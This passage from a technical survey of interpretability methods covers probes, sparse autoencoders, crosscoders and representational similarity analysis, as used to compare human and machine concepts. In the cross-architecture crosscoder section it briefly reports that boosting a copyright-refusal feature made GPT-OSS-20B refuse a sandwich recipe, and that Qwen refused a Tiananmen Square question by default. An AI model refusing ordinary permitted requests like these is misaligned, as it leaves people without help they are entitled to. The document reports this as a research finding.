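A linear probe can miss a concept that depends on a combination of directions. Chess players call a bishop bad if its own pawns stand on squares of its colour and get in its way. Suppose one direction in a network's activations is +1 if the bishop is on light squares and −1 if it is on dark squares, and a second does the same for the pawns. The bishop is bad at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and good at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The average activations for good and bad bishops are identical, and no straight line separates the two groups. A small nonlinear probe can separate them, but it may be combining the two directions itself, so its success doesn't show whether the network combines them.

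Nonlinear probes outperform linear ones in some cases but not in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on three language models and found that the concepts that were hard for linear probes stayed near chance with nonlinear ones. *PoolBench* concludes that a more expressive probe would not find these concepts, but its results rule out only the kind of nonlinear probe it tested.

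Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In some cases the vector worked at layers where linear decoders couldn't find the answer in the activations. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of these cases and failed in five others. Random-label controls also exposed six false positives. These steering results conflict with the prediction in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) that steering is unlikely to work where a nonlinear decoder does much better than a linear one. Researchers don't yet understand when each test fails, so a negative result on one is a reason to try the other.

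A search through single units can miss a concept even when it is encoded linearly. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the next layer could undo the rotation and leave the network's outputs unchanged. A linear probe can adjust to the rotation because it reads a weighted combination of units.

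Small datasets make these problems worse. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for representations of misconceptions in language models and found nonlinear probes no better than linear ones. But the dataset had only 565 examples. According to the paper, a larger probe might overfit at that size, and more data might reveal nonlinear structure.

### Does a chess network lose human concepts?

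In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's representations become less human as it gets closer to choosing a move. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six concepts from a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme. One was the knight outpost, a knight deep in the opponent's position that its own pawns protect.

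Three kinds of probe were tested for detecting these concepts at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Two, a sparse concept vector and a logistic regression, used only the activations at the token for the network's chosen move. The third, a small neural network, used the activations at all 79 tokens. The highest accuracy was 85.7%, for pawn play in the centre. Accuracy was typically highest in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

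Lomasov and colleagues also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorized openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. For knight outposts, the concept vector's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the network relies more on memorized patterns than on abstract concepts, and that its deeper layers develop "alien" representations.

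The decline across layers is real, but it has several possible explanations. The network may have discarded the concepts, moved them to other tokens, or encoded them nonlinearly. It may also have used them already, in which case the move token no longer needs them. The third probe was too weak to rule out a shift to other tokens. On ordinary chess it gave false negatives, scoring about 20 points below the concept vector even though its input included everything the concept vector used. It could have copied the logistic regression by ignoring every token but one.

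The high early scores are also questionable. One concept was the advance of the f, g and h pawns, which a probe at the move token might detect partly from which piece the network has chosen to move. If so, the later decline could reflect fading information about the raw input, an effect observed in RoBERTa with conditional probing. The paper reports no control task, comparison with the raw input, or intervention.

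The Chess960 result is also ambiguous. The network plays Chess960 much worse, so it may well represent those positions less clearly. But the probes were also trained on ordinary positions, so the drop may partly reflect patterns they learned there. Logistic regression probes trained on Chess960 alone were less accurate for all six concepts than probes trained on ordinary chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that the network finds Chess960 positions inherently harder to interpret. A simpler explanation is that there were only 40 positions per concept, while the activations have 1,024 dimensions. The better accuracy of the probes trained on ordinary chess also suggests that part of what they had learned carried over to the new positions.

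So the study shows that human concepts are harder to detect with these probes at the move token in deep layers. To show that the concepts are gone, the experimenters would need stronger probes at every token. They could also test whether the network uses the concepts by removing the concept vectors from an early layer. If the network then stopped making moves that rely on knight outposts, that would show that it uses the early representation, which might disappear later only because the network has already used it.

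### What it takes to claim absence

It is easy to prove that a concept is absent from a layer's activations when two inputs produce identical activations there but the concept applies to only one of them. Nothing computed from that layer alone can tell the two inputs apart. For example, an image network that receives only black-and-white photographs can't distinguish a red ball from a green one of the same brightness. Such cases should be very rare in language models, since different sentences almost never produce identical activations.

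A claim that a model lacks a concept usually rests on a failed search, so its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the concept if it was there. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded. The failure would be stronger evidence if the same method, with the same number of examples, found the concept in a model that certainly had it. For example, researchers could train a copy of the chess network to recognize knight outposts and then test their probe on the copy. If the probe failed there too, its failure on the original would not be evidence that the original lacks the concept.

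It also helps to specify whether the model is supposed to lack information about a concept or only to never use it. If the activations determine the position, they contain the information about knight outposts, so a claim that the information is missing is usually false. The claim that the network never uses the concept is more interesting, and the network's behaviour can be evidence against it. If the network reliably finds strong moves that depend on outposts, even in unfamiliar positions, a failed probe is more likely to have missed the concept, although the network may have found the moves some other way. If the network keeps missing such moves and searches of its activations also fail, the case for absence is much stronger, at least for the positions and methods tried.

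## Comparing lists of concepts

The two circles suggest a simple procedure for finding shared and machine-only concepts. List the concepts on each side, match the two lists, call the matched entries shared, and assign the rest to the side they came from. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists and $a \sim b$ means that two entries match, then

$$\text{shared} = \{a \in A : a \sim b \text{ for some } b \in B\}, \qquad A\text{-only} = \{a \in A : a \not\sim b \text{ for every } b \in B\}.$$

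An entry in list $A$ counts as shared if it has at least one good match in list $B$, and as $A$-only if it has none. If the tool that produced list $B$ overlooked a concept, that concept will look as if it belongs to $A$ alone.

Researchers have taken this procedure furthest in comparisons between two models, because they can examine the internals of both. They can run the same pictures through both networks, extract both lists with the same tool, and change a feature in either network to see the effect. A feature they find in only one model is a model-only feature, though it may still match an ordinary human concept.

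Much of this is impossible when one of the lists consists of human labels. A label has no direction in an activation space, so researchers can only compare the cases it covers with the cases that activate a feature. They can't search human representations for concepts the list left out, or edit a person's concept to test a suspected difference. A feature with no match on the list may therefore still correspond to a human concept. Comparing two models is easier, and it shows how well the procedure works when researchers have access to almost everything.

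### One model, many lists

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of a model's concepts, but the list is not unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

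An algorithm then paired the features one to one so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. It did this once for the vectors that detect each feature and once for the vectors that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met both conditions. In a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% did.

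Both lists in each pair came from the same model, so they should contain the same features. If they had come from different models, an experimenter might have reported that 58% or 70% of the features were model-only. Adding more runs reduces the unmatched share only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

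Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted quite accurately where it would fire. The feature it was paired with in the other autoencoder had almost nothing in common with it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

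The two dictionaries may often describe the same thing in different coordinates. Suppose each has three perpendicular directions that cover the same three-dimensional region. The first uses the coordinate axes, and the second uses $(2,-2,1)/3$, $(1,2,2)/3$ and $(2,1,-2)/3$. No direction in one has a cosine above 2/3 with any direction in the other, so a cut-off of 0.7 gives no matches.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in a large study across models, layers and types of autoencoder. Features that failed to reappear with a new seed lay mostly in regions that did reappear. They also had little effect on the model's predictions, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The instability is therefore less alarming than it would seem from the raw percentages. But discarding unstable features is risky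 in a search for machine-only concepts, because a concept nobody has noticed may well be a rare one.

Barez and colleagues list several other faults of sparse autoencoders, each of which can distort a comparison.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A small dictionary has *dog*, and a larger one has *puppy*, *sheepdog* and *greyhound* instead. | One-to-one matching pairs *dog* with one of the three at most, and the others look model-only. |
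| Absorption | A feature for words starting with L stays silent on "lion" because a more specific *lion* feature fires there. | The general feature has a gap, so it may not match an intact version in the other model. |
| Duplication | One dictionary contains the same feature twice. | The second copy has no partner left. |

All three faults tend to make two models look more different than they are, but tests on untrained networks suggest that models can also look more alike than they are. Researchers often score a feature by how well an automatically written description predicts when it fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores don't separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its interpretable features must reflect patterns in the text. Two models given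 the same text could have matching features for the same reason.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed frozen at random values. The fully trained ones were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, at predicting a label from a single feature in 21, and at changing the model's behaviour in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some real advantages may have gone undetected, but the partly random autoencoders clearly performed better than one would expect.

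A measure based on computation does better. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each feature after a component of the network depends on each feature before it. Far fewer of these dependencies were substantial in trained networks than in random networks, which is some evidence that the features reflect what the network has learned to do.

A comparison between models needs two baselines: the number of features that don't match when both dictionaries come from the same model, and the number that do match when one of the networks is untrained.

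### Learning one list for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once, instead of making separate lists and matching them afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for three image networks in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. ViT had been trained to classify labelled pictures, SigLIP to match pictures with text, and DinoV2 on pictures alone.

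Each model $i$ has its own encoder $E_i$, which turns its activations $x_i$ into a short list of active dictionary entries, and its own decoder $D_i$, which turns such a list back into activations. At each training step the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert x_j - D_j(E_i(x_i)) \rVert.$$

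If entry 12 fires when ViT processes a picture, all three decoders must use it, which pushes it to represent something the models share. The learned entries ranged from colours and curves to animal haunches and the faces in crowds. More universal entries also tended to matter more for rebuilding the activations. Thasarathan and colleagues also report features specific to DinoV2, and shared features that separate autoencoders had missed. However, the training rewards entries that serve all three models, so some of the extra sharing may come from the method.

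*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposed sharing more strictly. It used DINO, another image network, and the image and text halves of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The program adds up the three encoders' scores for each entry and makes all three streams use the entries with the highest totals. Its alignment score, the ratio of intersection to union used in the dogs and wolves example, was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder.

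Of SPARC's 8,192 entries, 84.4% were active for all three streams, and none was active for only one or two. Of the universal autoencoder's entries, 45.3% were active for all three and 51.3% for one or two. SPARC's selection rule explains why it had no entries active for only one or two streams, so their absence isn't evidence that the networks have no concepts of their own. SPARC is therefore poorly suited to finding a model-only concept, though it works well for following a shared concept from one network to another.

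Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that both methods align only the numbering of the entries, because each model keeps its own vector for each entry. They instead use one set of vectors for all the models, plus a private dictionary for each. The common dictionary alone accounted for 54% of the variation in the activations of ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2, and the private ones alone for 11%. However, the training adds a penalty whenever the common dictionary does badly by itself, partly to keep the private ones from accounting for most of the variation. A different penalty could have produced a different division, so these figures are not a clear measure of how much the networks share.

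### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models' activations together and rebuilds both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the version that Google had trained further for conversation. For a text $x$, the crosscoder computes one strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, but has a separate decoder vector for each model. Leaving out constant terms, it rebuilds the activations as

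$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is almost zero, feature $j$ contributes nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations. The creators of the crosscoder therefore took such a feature to be specific to the chat model. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

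A feature is chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

A feature that belongs to only one model should have a decoder vector near zero for the other model, but a near-zero vector doesn't prove that the feature belongs to only one model. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the loss for each active feature. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model in two ways.

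They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature always fires with strength 1, and the concept has size 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's. For each model, training sets the decoder length $d$ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty, say $(a-d)^2 + 0.8d$, where $a$ is the concept's true size. The minimum is at $d = a - 0.4$, or at zero if that is negative, so the chat vector shrinks from 1 to 0.6 and the base vector from 0.4 to 0. With the true sizes, $\Delta_j$ would be 0.8, which is too low for the feature to count as chat-only. The shrinkage raises it to 1, so a concept that both models have is classified as chat-only.

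A crosscoder can also report one shared concept as two model-only concepts, an error called Latent Decoupling. It can represent a concept that both models have with one shared feature, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same texts. If the decoder vectors have the same lengths in both cases, the L1 penalty is also the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features, including some whose activations had a cosine similarity of 1.

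Their test for both errors, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only feature and looks for the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The ratio of this to the same quantity for the chat model is near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed shows which error occurred. If the concept appears in the missed part, the base vector shrank too far, and if it appears in the rebuilt part, other features were already representing it.

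The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. The correction is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a decoder vector, so training is less likely to shrink one to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two features for one concept use up two of the activations it keeps. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. In a comparison of equal numbers of features from each crosscoder, it had more chat-specific features than the L1 crosscoder at every threshold tested.

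To check whether the features matter, Minder and colleagues added a set of chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the resulting word predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$ into two halves by rank. Near the start of a reply, the higher-ranked half reduced the gap by 50% and the lower-ranked half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta_j$ didn't pick out the features that mattered, but ranking by Latent Scaling did.

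The surviving features include one that fires when a user states something false and one for questions about the model's own experiences. But 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. Much of what is new in the chat model may therefore be tied to the format of a conversation. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations. The feature for false statements may be an old concept of this kind, since a model presumably doesn't need chat training to have a concept of falsehood.

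Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Training a model further on one narrow task may change its activations only slightly and on few inputs, so a feature for the change barely improves the reconstruction, and the crosscoder learns common shared features instead. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a training term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. They also test whether a direction is new by adding it to the original model. If this produces the further-trained model's behaviour, the original model already had the capability but didn't normally use it.

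### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different companies, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which do not have the same layers and similar weights as two versions of Gemma do. A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more. Even the 500 features most biased towards Llama were still partly shared with Qwen, with the Llama vector making up an average of 89% of the two vectors' combined length.

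The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into features for Llama alone, features for Qwen alone and shared features. For each feature in the first two groups, it fixes the other model's decoder vector at zero. The test data was artificial and contained 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The method found more of these 102 concepts than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of those were shared concepts that had ended up in a group reserved for one model.

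In the main experiments, 5% of the dictionary was reserved for features exclusive to one model. Training encourages use of these reserved places however similar the models are, so the number of exclusive features reflects this setting rather than how much the models differ. Identifying real differences therefore requires checking the features one at a time.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured how exclusive a feature is to one model without using the crosscoder's own alignment. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second, and had a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its effect did not carry over at all. The dedicated crosscoder's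 exclusive features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, while shared features scored almost identically in both.

A score of 5 is still not conclusive. The linear map minimizes the average error over ordinary text, so it may translate a rare direction badly even if the other model has a counterpart.

One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Tested on 30 prompts each, both features had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. In a second pair of models, a feature exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the experimenters had not expected. Turning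 the feature up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The Communist Party feature reappeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of three runs with different seeds. Most features in the exclusive groups did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, then following up with other tests.

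A feature found in only one model can represent a concept that other models and people also have. For example, Qwen has a direction for agreement with the Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and this direction affects what Qwen writes. People have this concept, and Llama may have it too.

### Two meanings of a match

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that the term "concept alignment" covers methods with different goals. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be two models' activations for the same input, with encoders $E_A$ and $E_B$ and decoders $D_A$ and $D_B$. Alignment can then mean any of four things.

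| | For each input | In distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $D_B(E_A(x_A)) = x_B$ | Over all inputs, the translated activations have the same distribution as model B's. |
| Concept consistency | $E_A(x_A) = E_B(x_B)$ | Over all inputs, the two models' codes have the same distribution. |

Translation means that model A's concepts are enough to rebuild model B's activations. Matching two lists of concepts requires consistency, which means that the same entries fire in both models.

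Suppose each autoencoder reconstructs its own model's activations perfectly, so that $D_B(E_B(x_B)) = x_B$. If the codes are also identical, then $D_B(E_A(x_A)) = D_B(E_B(x_B)) = x_B$, so translation is perfect too. But perfect translation shows only that $D_B$ turns both codes into the same activations. The codes can still differ, because a dictionary with more entries than the activations have dimensions can produce the same vector in several ways. For example, A's encoder might use entry 3 for *dog* and B's entry 7, while B's decoder has the same dog direction for both. Translation is then perfect, but comparing the lists gives one dog feature that only A uses and another that only B uses.

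Researchers trained autoencoders for different goals on ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2. They scored both properties by testing whether classifiers and edits designed on one model still worked on another.

| Training goal | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation for each input | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency for each input | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both for each input | 0.733 | 0.619 |
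| Both in distribution only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Both in distribution, with 1% of inputs paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Neither property reliably came with the other. The algebra requires identical codes and perfect reconstruction. Trained autoencoders only approximate both, so the low translation score in the second row does not contradict the algebra.

Matching distributions fails because a wrong translation can leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, if a collection contains as many dogs as cats, the translation could turn every dog into a cat and every cat into a dog. A few pairs of activations known to come from the same picture rule this out. Using 1% of the pairs was enough to equal or beat training on pairs alone, but with 0.1% the scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544. Needing so few pairs would help comparisons with people, where paired data are expensive, but both sides of this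 experiment were networks with an activation vector for every picture.

The framework also exposes a weakness in crosscoders. A crosscoder adds the outputs of its two encoders, so its features agree across models by construction. When Dhimoila and colleagues used each encoder by itself, the consistency score fell from 0.794 to 0. Finding a shared feature in a crosscoder therefore doesn't show that either model's activations alone would trigger it.

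Eight of the researchers' colleagues and relatives completed 2,063 trials to test whether the alignment scores correspond to anything people perceive. In each trial, the participant saw the pictures that most strongly activated an entry in one model, then picked which of two sets of pictures from another model looked more similar to them. One set belonged to the same entry and the other to a random one. People chose the matching set 66.5% of the time when the alignment score was high, 58.6% when it was low, and 51.7% for autoencoders trained without any alignment.

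After adjusting for differences between participants and between features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for well-aligned entries as for badly aligned ones, and 2.75 times as high as for the unaligned autoencoders. So the score tracks something people can see. But people still chose the wrong set in a third of the trials with well-aligned entries, and the test used only the pictures that activated each entry most, so two features that agree on those pictures can still differ on all the others.

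### From an unmatched concept to a different decision

A concept can be missing from a model without affecting what the model does. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents RSVC, a method that identifies the concepts on which two networks differ and connects those differences to what the networks do. A single similarity score for their whole activation spaces doesn't identify these concepts.

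RSVC starts with the pictures that the networks assign to a class, such as *barbell*, and cuts them into patches. It factorizes the first network's activations as $A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$, where the ten rows of $W_1$ are concept directions and $U_1$ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. It then trains a linear regression to predict each column of $U_1$ from all of the second network's activations, rather than matching the concepts against a list for the second network. The correlation between the predicted and actual values is the similarity score for that concept.

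This avoids half of the problem with dictionaries, because a concept that the second network has split or spread over many features can still score well. But the first list is still only one of many possible lists, and a low score is as ambiguous as the failure of any other linear probe.

RSVC passed a test with a known answer. The experimenters added a pink square to photographs of birds and trained two networks. In the first network's training pictures, the square appeared on 70% of those showing a duck called the common eider, so it was a useful clue. In the second network's, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that had a similarity of about 0 to anything in the second, while two other concepts matched well.

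To link a concept to behaviour, the experimenters replace its values in the first network with values predicted from the second, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the first network. As a baseline, they repeat this with values predicted from the first network's own activations. Worse predictions from the second network changed the output more when the concept was important, but had no effect when it was unimportant.

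In one comparison, the network ResNet-50 had a concept that humans also have, hands lifting a barbell. The best prediction of this concept from ViT-S, a network with a different architecture, was too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. This suggests that ViT-S doesn't represent the lifting itself, at least not linearly at the layer tested.

Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference in behaviour to the combined effect of many concepts with medium similarity and medium importance, rather than to clear cases like this. Across four pairs of networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, and only some models had important concepts that were nearly absent from the other model in the pair. Someone comparing lists has to label each of the medium-similarity concepts as either shared or model-only.

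## Comparing the structure of human and machine representations

Researchers can also compare people and models without lists, by looking at which things each treats as similar. People who think a whale is more like a dog than a shark reveal something about how they group animals, even if they can't state the principle. Researchers can test a network the same way by checking whether its activations for a whale are closer to its activations for a dog or for a shark.

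Researchers can compare the structure of human and machine representations without labels for either one, even if their axes don't match. But the comparison only shows how items are arranged, so a claim about a particular concept requires further steps.

### Two matrices and a correlation

The standard method is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe a representation by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. They compare this matrix with one for the same stimuli from a different brain, a model or a behavioural experiment. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare people with monkeys. The researchers showed both species pictures of animate and inanimate objects while scanning the people's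 brains and recording from neurons in the monkeys'. They could measure how different the responses to two pictures were in each species, even though no point in a human brain scan corresponds to a particular monkey neuron.

Suppose people rate the similarity of a dog, a wolf, a lizard and a fern on a scale from 0 to 1:

| People | Dog | Wolf | Lizard | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
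| Wolf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lizard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fern | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

A researcher runs pictures of the same four things through an image network and computes the cosine between each pair of activation vectors:

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Lizard | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wolf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lizard | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fern | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

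Each matrix is symmetric, so it contains six different pairs. Reading along the rows above the diagonal gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3) for people and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8) for the network. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these two lists is 0.66. Many researchers prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs, because human ratings and cosines need not use their scales in the same way. The two rankings differ by one place for wolf–lizard, one for dog–lizard and two for lizard–fern, so

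$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2)}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.83.$$

Neither number shows that the disagreement comes mainly from one pair. The network puts the lizard next to the fern, perhaps because both are green, and without that pair the two rankings are identical. If the researcher had left the fern out of the test, the rank correlation would have been 1.

### Finding dimensions from the odd one out

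Rating scales are awkward for large collections, so many studies use the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. For example, people would group a dog with a lizard when the third object is a fern, but perhaps not when it is a wolf. The main collection of answers contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS database. It includes only about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

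A statistical model fills in the rest. It gives each object $i$ a list of weights $x_i$, none of them negative, and takes the similarity of two objects to be the product $x_i \cdot x_j$. The probability that someone pairs $i$ with $j$ and rejects $k$ is then

$$p(\{i,j\} \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for red things. A ladybird has weights (1, 1), a dog (2, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1). The similarities are 2 for ladybird and dog, 1 for ladybird and fire engine, and 0 for dog and fire engine. The model predicts that about 67% of people will reject the fire engine, 24% the dog and 9% the ladybird.

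The program learns dimensions such as animals or redness without being given them in advance. It starts with random weights on 100 or more dimensions and adjusts them to make the observed answers as probable as possible. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each object ends up with only a few properties and many dimensions disappear. Because the weights can't be negative, one property can't cancel another. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

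The result is again a list, and like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it depends on the fitting method. The advantage is that researchers can fit the same kind of list to people and to a model from their answers to the same task.

### An image network's animals include cages

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the dimensions underlying odd-one-out choices for people and VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They derived VGG-16's choices from its activations just before the output for 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. In each triplet, they found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They obtained 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices, compared with 68 from the human judgements.

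The two similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. To explain this correlation, two raters classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as being food or an animal. VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed dimensions, such as roundness or being both green and organic. Four other networks also had a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

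The experimenters paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The highest correlations were about 0.80, but even these pairs differed in content. The animal dimension from the human data consistently gave animals high weights. Its counterpart in VGG-16 gave very low weights to some animals and high weights to cages, mesh and various natural objects. A dimension for stringy things likewise included objects that weren't stringy.

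This discrepancy is troubling because the network's dimensions had passed the usual checks. Heat maps showed that each dimension responded to the relevant parts of each picture. Pictures generated to maximize a dimension looked like its label, and edits to colour, shape or background mostly had the predicted effect. Someone looking only at the network would have concluded that it had an animal dimension much like ours. The difference appeared only when the experimenters looked for pictures with a high weight on the human dimension and a low weight on the network's, or the reverse.

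Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from each fitted description and recomputed the probability of the choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 rejected the same object, but different dimensions best accounted for the choice. Because the dimensions were removed from the statistical description and not from VGG-16, this result shows which dimensions best account for the choices that the experimenters derived from the activations, but not which ones VGG-16 uses to classify photographs.

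### Language models lean the other way

Language models can do the task themselves. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements from each of two models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 read each object's name and a short description, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the pictures. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier analysis of the human data.

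Du and colleagues found that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. This is a lenient standard, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues also report correlations of 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. These measure how well the dimensions fitted to each system reproduce that same system's judgements of 48 objects, and should not be read as the models' agreement with human judgements.

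Animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Only people had dimensions for *red*, *white*, *black* and *tubular*, while the models had narrower categories that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. So people rely on visual properties more than these models do, but they looked strongly semantic compared with VGG-16, even though both studies used the same human data. "Semantic" and "visual" here describe how people differ from the model they are compared with, so neither description carries over to comparisons with other models.

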